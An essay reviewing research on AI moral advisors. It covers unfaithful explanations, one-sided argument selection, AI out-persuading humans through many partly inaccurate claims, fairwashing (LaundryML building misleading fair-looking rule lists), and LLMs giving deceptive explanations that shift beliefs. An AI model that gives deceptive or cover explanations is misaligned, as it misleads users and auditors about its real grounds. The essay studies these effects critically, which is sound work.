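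The objection succeeds against anyone who would reject every system that can't fully account for its verdicts, since no human decision-maker could meet that standard. It is much weaker against a demand that systems be tested, because machines are far easier to test than people. A company can run April's application through its software a thousand times and change only her race, but it can't do that with Herbert because he would remember her.

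## Can a reason be useful if it did not produce the verdict?

Suppose researchers examined Tom's advisor and found that it advises against lying in every case. Dana's plan to quit her job made no difference to its verdict, so the explanation that cited her plan was unfaithful. But Dana is still about to quit based on Tom's answer, and that is still a reason not to lie to her.

People often use reasons that did not produce the verdict. A barrister's argument can be good even if she would have argued the other side had they hired her first, and a doctor who smokes can explain well why his patient should stop. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, apply the same idea to language models. In their view, these models produce text without concern for truth, but this is irrelevant when readers change their minds because of reasons they have judged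 for themselves. They compare the model to a friend who talks someone out of buying an expensive mountain bike. The friend may know nothing about her taste in bikes, but he reminds her that she only wants to cycle five flat, paved miles to work, and she can see that he is right.

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a consideration supports a verdict depends on whether it is true and how it bears on the case, and not on who mentions it or why.
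2. A user can sometimes judge both of these things for herself.
3. When she does, her conclusion rests on her own judgement and not on the system's word.
4. The way the system reached its verdict affects only how much its word is worth.

So when a user judges a reason for herself, it makes no difference to her conclusion whether that reason produced the system's verdict.

It is hard to deny that a consideration supports a verdict equally well wherever the consideration comes from. Landes and colleagues point out that Sonja could have found the mistake in her statistics just as well if a text-to-speech program had produced gibberish that happened to sound like Rahij's joke, even though nobody would have meant anything by it.

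Users can judge only some reasons for themselves. Tom can ask Dana whether she is about to quit, but many stated reasons rest on facts that a user can't check. People also combine judging a reason with trusting the person who gives it. The cyclist might change her mind partly because of the five flat miles and partly because she trusts her friend, and to the extent that she trusts him, it matters how he reached his advice. The next section covers how often users judge the reasons they are given. The argument also faces objections that apply even to users who try to judge them.

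### When the other side is missing

A user can judge every stated reason correctly and still be misled if the system leaves out the reasons against its verdict. Suppose ten considerations of equal weight bear on whether Herbert should interview April, six in favour and four against. The software advises against it and lists only the four. Each one is true and relevant, and if Herbert weighs them perfectly, he will turn her down, even though the ten together favour an interview.

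*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much selected arguments can shift belief. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. When the model was free to say anything, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points out of 100. When the model was told to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 4.55 points, although an automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false.

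Some of that remaining effect may come from false claims, since 5.9% of the model's checkable claims in favour of the theories were still clearly false. The rest presumably came from true statements that the model chose to support a false conclusion. The instruction removed almost two-thirds of the effect, which is encouraging. But a typical conspiracy theory has few true facts in its favour, whereas a moral dilemma has good considerations on each side, so a one-sided moral advisor would seldom need to say anything false.

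Users can ask a system for the reasons it left out. In a 2023 article from the University of Southern Denmark, Andreas Ostermaier, an economist who has studied ChatGPT's moral advice, suggests that users who have been given the pros ask for the cons, then check with another chatbot and perhaps with other people. A system that has already given its verdict might supply weak cons, so it is probably better to start a new conversation and ask for the best case on the other side.

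Faithfulness alone would not solve the problem either. If the software never took the six points in April's favour into account, a faithful explanation would leave them out too. Faithfulness would help only if the software had taken those points into account but left them out of its explanation. The argument therefore survives this objection if it adds the condition that the user also considers the reasons against the verdict. Herbert can do this because he has April's application in front of him. Someone who knows little about a question may not notice that anything is missing.

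### Arguments for either verdict

In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they then showed people a trolley problem along with one of six answers, three for the sacrifice and three against. In one version of the problem, a switch diverts the trolley towards the one person, and in the other, someone has to push him off a bridge to stop the trolley.

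People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge version, the advice changed which verdict the majority gave. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed moral advisor made little difference. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without advice, but the verdicts they said they would have given without it also varied with the advice they had read.

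Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 recruits because the others could not correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the results describe the more attentive readers. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced their decisions about as much as an expert's did, though it barely affected some decisions.

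ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2022, and *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* calls for new research on ChatGPT's moral leanings. But even a model with consistent views could argue for either verdict on request. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue against conspiracy theories, it lowered people's belief in them by 12.9 points, about as much as it raised belief when told to argue for them.

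An argument is better evidence for a verdict when it would have been hard to argue as convincingly for the opposite verdict. Suppose Tom has a friend who can find a convincing argument for 80% of right verdicts and only 20% of wrong ones. If Tom starts out 50% confident in her verdict and she gives him a convincing argument, he should become 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80% confident that she is right. If an AI system can find a convincing argument for 95% of right verdicts and 90% of wrong ones, its argument should move him from 50% to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

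AI systems have become very good at finding convincing arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or AI who argued for it. Some of the humans were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. These debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

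The same was true of donations to charity. People who talked to an AI system gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had a neutral chat, while people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

How the systems won is more worrying for the argument than the fact that they won. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. So feeling convinced seems to be a poor guide to whether the reasons are good, at least when they arrive quickly and in large numbers.

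These systems were trying to persuade, which a moral advisor does not have to do. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A defender of the argument can reply that Tom was supposed to evaluate the system's reasons, not count their mere existence as evidence. If a system writes proofs of two contradictory claims, at least one proof has a flaw, and a mathematician can find it without knowing anything about the system.

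This reply works when the user can check an argument from beginning to end, but moral arguments can seldom be checked that way. The case for telling Dana the truth and the case for sparing her feelings may both be sound as far as they go, and Tom then has to weigh them. A system that can argue either side well helps him do this, because he can read the strongest version of each case. Overly cautious developers could make this harder. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, which seems right, but an advisor that refused to argue one side of a real dilemma would make selection worse.

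Tom, like Howell's Sam, might still be unable to decide. If he then lets the system's verdict settle the matter, he is relying on the system after all, and he has to care how it reached that verdict.

### The next case

Someone who reads a system's reason is likely to expect the system to act on it again. Suppose a hospice tests an advisor on when to give patients upsetting news. In ten test cases the advisor recommends telling the patient, and explains that dying people have a right to plan the time they have left. The nurses agree, and the hospice adopts the system. But the advisor follows the leanings of whoever is asking, and the nurses who tested it all favoured telling patients. A month later, when a nurse who dreads the conversation asks about a very similar patient, the advisor recommends saying nothing and explains that patients need hope.

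The reason the advisor gave during the test was a good one, and the nurses may have been right to accept it. But the hospice could not use it to predict what the advisor would do next. The experiments with planted hints suggest that this kind of failure is realistic.

A faithful explanation would have revealed that tone affected the advisor's verdicts. The hospice could also have discovered this through testing, by putting the same ten cases to the advisor in a reluctant tone and seeing the verdicts change. A good record of verdicts can even predict future ones when nobody knows the reasons behind them. But testing would have revealed the effect of tone only if the testers had thought to vary it.

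A better reply is that many users don't need to predict the system. When Tom asks about his brother and the used car, he will get new reasons and can judge those. Prediction matters much more to people who act on verdicts without examining the reasons each time, or who decide whether others should use the system.

### Good reasons as cover

An organisation can also use a respectable reason to hide a bad one. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title term for creating the false impression that a company's models are fair. They imagine a company whose customers sue it and demand an explanation of its decisions. The company looks for a short list of rules that gives nearly the same verdicts as its model but appears fairer, and presents the list as the explanation.

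To show that this is possible, they wrote a program called LaundryML, which looks for lists of rules with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length.

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different verdicts. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of people who get a favourable verdict. Length is the number of rules. The company sets β and λ according to how much it cares about looking fair and keeping the list short.

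The researchers trained a model on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people demanding an explanation, the model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. LaundryML found a list of rules that matched the model's predictions for 90.8% of these people but had a gap of 5.8 points. On data about reoffending, a model's gap between racial groups was 17 points and the list's was 8, but the list matched the model only 74.8% of the time, which a careful auditor might well notice.

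A person who complains alone is in a weaker position. For each rejected woman they examined in the census data, the researchers found a list of rules that also rejected her but had no gap between men and women with similar records. She would see rules that treated the sexes equally and matched her own verdict, and she would have no other verdicts to check them against.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found that these explanations can also fit decisions about people outside the group they were made for, which makes fairwashing hard to detect. A misleading explanation may therefore predict a system's next verdict quite well and still hide the grounds for it.

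A company may not even need a special program. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that he would have got the loan if he had belonged to that group, but instead it tells him that he would have got it with twice the income. This may well be true, and he could check every figure in it without learning that the bank favours another group.

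*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how misleading reasons affect people's beliefs. 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and people could revise their ratings. About half the labels were wrong, and about half the participants also received explanations.

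GPT-3 wrote the explanations by continuing from the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so the verdict always came first. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation for calling it true described a nationwide bus tour.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a preprint by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), reports that a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that an explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This last comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and because an honest explanation will often agree with what people already think, so they have less reason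 to change their ratings.

Participants were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation did not logically support the label. So they had some success at judging, from the words on the screen, whether a reason supported a conclusion. But most of them probably had to take it on trust that there had been a bus tour. The experiment is good evidence of the harm that reasons can do when users can't check the facts. It is weaker evidence about Tom's case, because he can phone Dana to check.

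The best reply to the objection about cover is that fairwashing misleads people about the system but does not settle whether the verdict was right. If the rejected applicant could not have repaid the loan without hardship, that is a good reason to refuse him, whatever the bank's actual reason was. He may be glad to know it, but he may also want to know whether the bank would have refused someone from the favoured group with the same income, and he cannot learn that from an argument about hardship, however sound.

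### What each use requires

Whether a reason has to be faithful therefore depends on what someone wants to do with it. An auditor needs faithful reasons because she is investigating the system, and a sound reason that played no part in the verdict would distract her. She can sometimes run tests instead of using explanations, but a good argument can't replace a test or a faithful explanation. Accountability also requires faithful reasons. If April asks Herbert why he turned her down, he owes her the reasons he based the decision on, and better ones that he thought of later would be no defence. People who need to predict a system can use an unfaithful explanation if someone has tested that it fits the system's behaviour on cases like theirs.

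Someone deliberating about her own decision needs much less. The reasons have to be true, relevant and balanced, and she has to be able to judge them, because otherwise she is back to trusting the system.

Learning may require even less, since ethics teachers assign bad arguments on purpose so that students can find the flaws. Balance matters more over time, though, because a student who spent a year reading sound arguments for only one side would probably learn to overlook the other.

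In practice, one explanation often has to serve several of these purposes. Herbert reads the software's reasons to decide about April and to monitor the software. A good argument helps him decide, but it may make him worse at monitoring because it gives him no cause to look further. It would make sense to give him two texts, one setting out the considerations for and against interviewing April and the other reporting what influenced the ranking, as far as tests can establish it.

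Krügel and colleagues would prefer chatbots to respond to requests for moral advice with arguments on both sides and no verdict. Without a verdict, the arguments could not misrepresent how the system reached one, although the system would still choose which arguments to include. They also point out that everyday dilemmas are varied and subtle, so a chatbot may fail to recognise one and simply answer the user's question.

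## Do people weigh the reasons or follow the verdict?

Tom can use his advisor's reasons without worrying much about where they came from, as long as he judges them for himself. But he might instead follow the verdict just because it comes with reasons that look sensible at a glance. Psychologists have tested which of these people do by giving some participants advice with reasons and others the same advice without them. If people weigh the reasons, the advice should influence them much less when the reasons are missing.

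### With and without an argument

In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed 1,269 people the bridge version of the trolley problem. Everyone also read a piece of advice for or against sacrificing one man to save five. Some of the advice included a short argument and some did not, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor, which made eight groups. The participants then gave their own verdict. The preprint, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives these results for people who thought ChatGPT had advised them:

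| | Approved after advice for the sacrifice | Approved after advice against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

*Justification optional* (2026), the journal version, reports that people did not accept advice more readily when it came with reasons, whether the advisor was a machine or a human. So the result doesn't seem to be specific to machines.

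The gap was 11 points smaller with an argument than without one, but this could easily be chance. If the eight groups were about equal in size, each had about 159 people, and the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. The arguments could therefore have widened the gap by up to 3 points or narrowed it by up to 25. Either way, adding an argument did little to increase the influence of the advice.

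Everyone in the experiment received advice, so it can't show how much of the gap came from advice for the sacrifice and how much from advice against it. The researchers also didn't ask for a verdict before people read the advice, so they couldn't count how many changed their minds.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas because few people ever have to decide whether to push someone off a bridge. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it could sell for $300 online. Participants, all in the UK, answered on a slider from −50 (take the extra money) to 50 (keep the promise).

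In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. Some believed ChatGPT had written it, and others believed a philosopher with a PhD had. GPT-4o wrote all of it. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 vs. 51 out of 100), but the advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

In the second study, 490 people first answered the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. They then helped to test "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either very useful advice or useless advice that looked useful. When one participant asked how to handle a group project with lazy teammates, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful advice at 38 and the useless advice at −33.

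Everyone then read a coherent paragraph of advice on the original dilemma, supposedly from the same advisor, and answered again. Advice to act selfishly moved people about 18 points in that direction, whether the advisor's earlier advice had been useful or useless. Advice to act generously moved them about 6 points the other way if the earlier advice had been useful and 11 points if it had been useless, a difference that could well be due to chance.

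This behaviour would be strange if the participants were deferring, since people who defer rely mainly on the advisor's record. But the paragraph contained reasons, which can be good even when the advisor is bad, so perhaps the participants weighed those instead.

The third study tested this with 663 new participants. This time the advisor had always been useful, and it always recommended the selfish option. The advice on the laptop came in three versions:

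- With good reasons, it mentioned that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades or education, and that the uncle would probably understand.
- With no reasons, it gave the recommendation and then neutrally restated the dilemma, so that the text was about as long.
- With absurd reasons, it warned that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and it cited the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels.

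A recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it, though Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it. The groups given good reasons or no reasons moved an average of 8.4 points towards the selfish option, so the group given good reasons moved about 10. The 3-point difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

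Landes and colleagues conclude that advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. That is a fair summary, but the difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, calculated from the published statistics. Good reasons may have added nothing or as much as 7 points, which would have doubled the effect of a recommendation without reasons. A large benefit is less likely given the bridge experiment, where arguments if anything made the advice less persuasive.

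Landes and colleagues interpret people as deferring conditionally, accepting advice unless something looks wrong, rather than blindly accepting whatever the advisor recommends. They suggest that people check whether the advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, go along with it, much as they might glance over a routine email drafted by a chatbot before sending it.

How well conditional deference protects people depends on what they check. A patient who relies on a doctor because the doctor is licensed and has a good record is also deferring conditionally, and sensibly. The participants seem to have ignored the record and looked for warning signs in the text. This catches obvious nonsense such as fortune-telling squirrels, but bad moral advice from a current language model usually reads much like good advice.

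People also described their own thinking inaccurately. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers hardly moved further than those of people who read none. In all three groups, participants largely said that the advice had not affected their answer. Asking people is therefore not enough to find out whether they weigh reasons.

### When the machine gives odd verdicts

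*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasons made a large difference. The researchers, who work in a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers.

The researchers divided 165 people into four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered without hearing anyone else's answers. Another group answered in a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and all gave the same scripted answer. The remaining two groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI system. One heard only the answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as "option B preserves more lives". On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what the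 researchers took to be accepted moral norms.

A member of the team played recordings in a robotic voice in place of a real AI system. This is a reasonable way to study how people respond to something they believe is an AI, and it let the researchers control what people heard. But it can't show how people would respond to the longer, more fluent arguments that real systems produce.

Venerina and colleagues measured conformity by the average distance between each person's ratings and a set of reference answers, treating a smaller distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for people who heard only the AI's answers, 1.23 for people who also heard its reasons, and 1.12 for people in the video call. The two AI groups differed by 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The group that heard the AI's reasons did not differ significantly from the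 human group.

This result is hard to weigh because the paper contradicts itself about what the numbers mean. It says the reference answers came from the control group, who had heard no advice. If so, a smaller distance would mean that people had stayed closer to what they would have said anyway, which is the opposite of conforming. Elsewhere the paper defines conformity as agreement with the AI's odd answers. It describes those answers as deontological in one place, but suggests in another that the AI's reasoning pushed people towards utilitarian ones. It also reports no test of whether either AI group conformed more than the control group.

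The interviews afterwards are easier to interpret. People who had heard only the AI's answers tended to dismiss the ones they disagreed with. One called the AI "a soulless machine", and others thought it needed more training. People who had also heard its reasons were more respectful. One had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI said the situation was ambiguous because everyone involved had been in the same position.

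Participants also wrote each answer down privately after saying it aloud. In the video call, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds, whereas the human group had only got them to agree aloud. A simpler explanation is that people have little cause to hide their opinions from a machine, so their spoken and written answers would match whether or not the machine had influenced them.

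### Whom would people ask?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the advisor for the participants. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, let 121 people in the US and UK choose their own. A questionnaire first measured what each person valued. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas adapted from *MoReBench*, along with three AI advisors' replies to each one.

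In one dilemma, the user has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and staying home to prepare a presentation. Someone who cared more about other people than about achievement would have seen the replies below. The last column gives each advisor's share of the choices across all eight dilemmas.

| What the advisor shares with the user | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
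| Decision and values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about Maya | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Values only | Stay at home | You can't sustain the friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular advisor appealed to the user's own values and recommended the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an advisor to offer alternatives based on what they already care about. If so, people are much more interested in reasons than the other experiments suggest.

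However, the "user's decision" in this experiment was the option that the questionnaire scores favoured. Participants never said what they would do. Someone who cares more about friends than about work may still want to stay at home this time, and only one advisor recommended that, while anyone who wanted to go to the party had two advisors to choose between. So the 40% may be the share of cases in which people preferred the option that the scores did not favour.

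The fairest test of whether people care about the reasons is to compare the two advisors that always made the same recommendation. People chose them 31% and 29% of the time, which is not a significant difference. The researchers had also written replies that recommended the other option for the other value, but they didn't show them. Showing them would have allowed the same comparison for that option.

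Next, participants considered new tasks, such as making an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisors would say. They turned down all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message for them to check, and 38% of choices about who should act on their behalf. They no longer preferred the advisor that shared only their values. People whose values favored one side more strongly were also more reluctant to accept help. The third of participants with the strongest preferences refused a draft in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

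These choices had no real consequences, but they suggest that many people want to make moral decisions themselves. They can still be influenced when they ask for advice, as happened to the participants who wrongly thought AdviceAI had not affected them.

### What could reconcile the results?

If we set aside the doubts about how Venerina and colleagues measured conformity, reasons may matter most when a verdict would look wrong without them. Plenty of people would take an extra $100 for a laptop, so a recommendation to do so seems acceptable without reasons. Participants found the answers from Venerina and colleagues' machine odd, and those who heard no reasons blamed poor training. A sentence of moral philosophy may have been enough to remove that suspicion. If so, the reasons worked without anyone weighing them very carefully, and both results fit conditional deference.

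The bridge experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. Pushing a man to his death is a shocking recommendation, yet 77% of participants approved of it after a recommendation given without reasons. Repetition might explain the difference, because one surprising verdict could reflect something people had missed, while twelve make the machine look broken. Participants may also have trusted ChatGPT more than an unfamiliar robotic voice.

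The direction of the advice also matters. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found in four studies that AI and human advice had about the same influence on moral decisions. But in dilemmas about sacrificing someone, deontological advice reliably changed people's choices and utilitarian advice hardly did, although both came with some explanation. In everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and egoistic advice worked. So results from testing reasons with advice in one direction may not hold for the other. Landes and colleagues tested reasons only with selfish advice. Someone who already wants the extra $100 may just be looking for permission, but persuading someone to give it up might take a good argument.

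The experiments also measured different things. A slider records a shift from certainty to doubt that a yes-or-no verdict misses. Choosing whom to consult doesn't measure persuasion, since people may consult an advisor because they expect to disagree with it. Only Landes and colleagues matched the length of the advice with and without reasons. In the Sberbank experiment, the justifications made the machine talk for longer, which might have made it seem more competent regardless of what it said.

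One experiment could test most of these explanations. It would give people ordinary and odd verdicts, with and without reasons, either once or a dozen times, and record their answers before and after on the same scale.

### What "no difference" shows about deference

People may weigh reasons even if they are equally persuaded without them. Those given an argument may weigh it and find it convincing, while those given only a recommendation may defer to it because they have nothing else to base a judgment on.

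Landes, Voinea and Uszkai point out that a bare recommendation can also make people think. A participant who reads "sell it online" may ask himself why. He has already read about the extra $100 in the dilemma and again in the neutral restatement, so he might weigh the same considerations as someone who read them in the advice.

Participants who were given absurd reasons, such as one about fortune-telling squirrels, moved away from the recommendation. If they had simply weighed the reasons, they should have ignored the absurd ones and kept their original views. They seem instead to have treated a silly argument as evidence that the recommendation was bad. They may have thought that the advisor had malfunctioned, or that anyone with a better argument would have used it. These are sensible inferences about the advice, but they don't involve weighing the reasons for and against selling the laptop.

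The experiments show that people can be persuaded without reading reasons, and that adding reasons to a verdict won't necessarily make them judge it for themselves. To find out whether people weigh reasons, researchers could keep the verdict fixed and vary the strength of the reasons, within the range a sensible advisor might write. People who weigh them should shift further toward the verdict when the reasons are strong than when they are weak. Researchers could also follow the advice with an altered case, like the used car in Tom's example.

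### Tasks with a right answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure misplaced deference, which they call over-reliance, directly by counting how often people accept an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level.

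Suppose an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and explanations raise the share of its answers that people accept from 70% to 80%, for right and wrong answers alike. People then accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. Their scores may go up, but they are no better at telling which answers to accept. Park and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

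Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI that suggested the way out. When a maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the suggestion easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so over-reliance isn't simply a fixed weakness in how people think.

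Another remedy is to make people do some work before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least. A commercial developer might therefore hesitate to adopt them.

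The wording of an answer can also help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people answering medical questions agreed with an AI less often, and got more answers right, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person.

It is unclear how well these remedies would work for moral advice. The maze results suggest that reasons will help most when they point to something a user can easily check, such as whether Dana is about to quit her job. But to check how the advisor weighed her interests, Tom would have to weigh them himself, which is the work he hoped to avoid.

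Advice can also sway people who have already decided. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study answered the dilemma before the advice shifted their answers, and Wolff found that people often revised their moral decisions when later advice opposed them. Deciding first may still help, because people who hadn't decided might have shifted even further.

Telling users that the advice comes from a machine seems to do even less. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, concluded that such transparency "seems ineffective" and proposed training people in digital literacy instead. Training might teach people that chatbots can argue for either side, but they would still have to remember this when a chatbot gives them a reasonable-sounding answer. It may be more effective for the advisor to prompt users to weigh the reasons themselves. Tom's could ask him to write down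 the best case for lying to Dana and the best case for telling her the truth before it shows its verdict.

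## Does using such systems build moral skill or erode it?

Most experiments on moral advice last a single session, so they can't show what happens to someone who consults an advisor every week for years. She might absorb its reasons and judge better on her own, or she might lose the habit of looking for reasons herself. Philosophers have mostly approached the question by comparing moral judgement with other skills, and the most relevant learning experiments also come from other fields, such as mathematics and medicine.

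### Learning to be honest

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, holds that people acquire virtues through practice. A child first tells the truth by following the example of someone honest. With practice she comes to see for herself what is good about honesty, and she learns whom to tell the truth to, when, how, and how much of it. Vallor thinks virtue requires more than this practical knowledge, since someone could know how to break bad news honestly but do it only when it benefits them.

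Vallor's argument that machines threaten moral skill, which she developed further in 2015, borrows from the sociology of work. When factories adopted automated machine tools, machinists' skills lost much of their value. A machine that takes over moral decisions could similarly remove people's chances to learn to make them. Her main example is a soldier who supervises autonomous weapons. He needs good judgement about the use of force to correct them, but he may have made very few decisions about it himself.

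Vallor calls whether a technology erodes moral skill an empirical question that depends on the context in which people use it. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them more demanding work. In the 1920s, some people feared that the telephone would ruin people's capacity for moral interaction.

According to *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023), in her 2015 account a learner needs good models to follow, motivation, cognitive and emotional resources, and enough opportunities to practise. A system that gives reasons could supply the model, but it is much less clear that it supplies the practice, because reading a reason is different from finding one. When Tom reads that a lie would deny Dana the chance to make an informed decision, he practises following an argument and perhaps judging it. To find that reason himself, he would have had to pick out Dana's plan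 to quit her job from everything else he knows about her, and discard other considerations that seemed important at first.

Reading can still be a good way to start. In algebra experiments published in 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who studied worked solutions then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised by solving problems. But the advantage didn't carry over to problems with a different structure. Moral beginners may also learn a lot from reading good reasons, but they would still have to show that they can judge a case that looks different, as the one about the used car does from the one about the novel.

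### Learning what to notice

Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that paying attention to what matters morally is a skill, like an expert bicycle mechanic's ability to see that worn gear teeth will make the chain skip, where a novice sees only metal parts. Moral attention has standards of success, people learn it through practice guided by those standards, and the tools they use shape it.

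They distinguish four ways in which attention can be better or worse: what a person attends to, how much, in what way and why. Suppose a man's friend is depressed after a divorce. He should notice her messages about it and give them more time than he gives to celebrity gossip. Ideally, the messages should hold his attention without effort. And he should read them because he cares about her, not because he enjoys the drama.

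Schuster and Lazar focus mainly on the systems that choose what people see on social media. If a man reads a friend's posts only because they appear in his feed, he may forget about her when they stop appearing. He also can't adopt the system's reasons for showing him her posts, because an opaque system doesn't give him any.

A system that states good reasons would fix that last problem. Tom can adopt the advisor's reason and tell Dana the truth because she is relying on him. But the advisor has already identified what matters in her situation, and on this account doing that is a large part of the skill. Tom also gets less useful feedback. Schuster and Lazar describe how a child who stares at someone in a wheelchair learns from being told not to stare, and from whether people respond to her attention with irritation or appreciation. If Tom follows the advisor and Dana is grateful, he learns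 that the advisor identified the right thing, but not whether he would have noticed it himself.

Lack of practice may also make people worse supervisors. Schuster and Lazar cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this problem in industrial automation in 1983, and more recent evidence that drivers of partly automated cars tend to stop watching closely enough to take over when the car fails. If years of relying on the system make a user worse at spotting bad reasons, the argument that an unfaithful reason is harmless so long as she can judge it for herself will apply to her less and less.

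Schuster and Lazar concede that their evidence on recommendation systems is indirect and correlational. They partly blame the major platforms, which did not give independent researchers the access needed to run experiments.

### Can an institution lose a moral skill?

Hovd agrees that deskilling is a real danger but thinks Vallor is wrong about where it happens. If soldiers could acquire military virtue only in war, most would acquire little of it, because the average modern soldier sees so little combat. Civilians would also be unqualified to judge what an army does. Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops to stop the My Lai massacre in 1968. His family had denounced racism in the segregated South, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church. He probably had much of his courage and judgement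 before he went to war.

This is a good reply if the machine makes decisions in only one part of life. An officer who leaves targeting decisions to software still has to be fair to his children and honest with his friends. The reply is weaker when the machine is a general-purpose chatbot, because people can ask it about their children and friends too, which also puts the ordinary practice that Hovd relies on at risk.

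Hovd's own account of deskilling concerns institutions. Technology can change what a profession does until its members' moral skills no longer fit the job. Similarly, a basketball player who excels at dunking becomes less effective if the league bans dunks, as American college basketball did from 1967 to 1976, although he hasn't changed.

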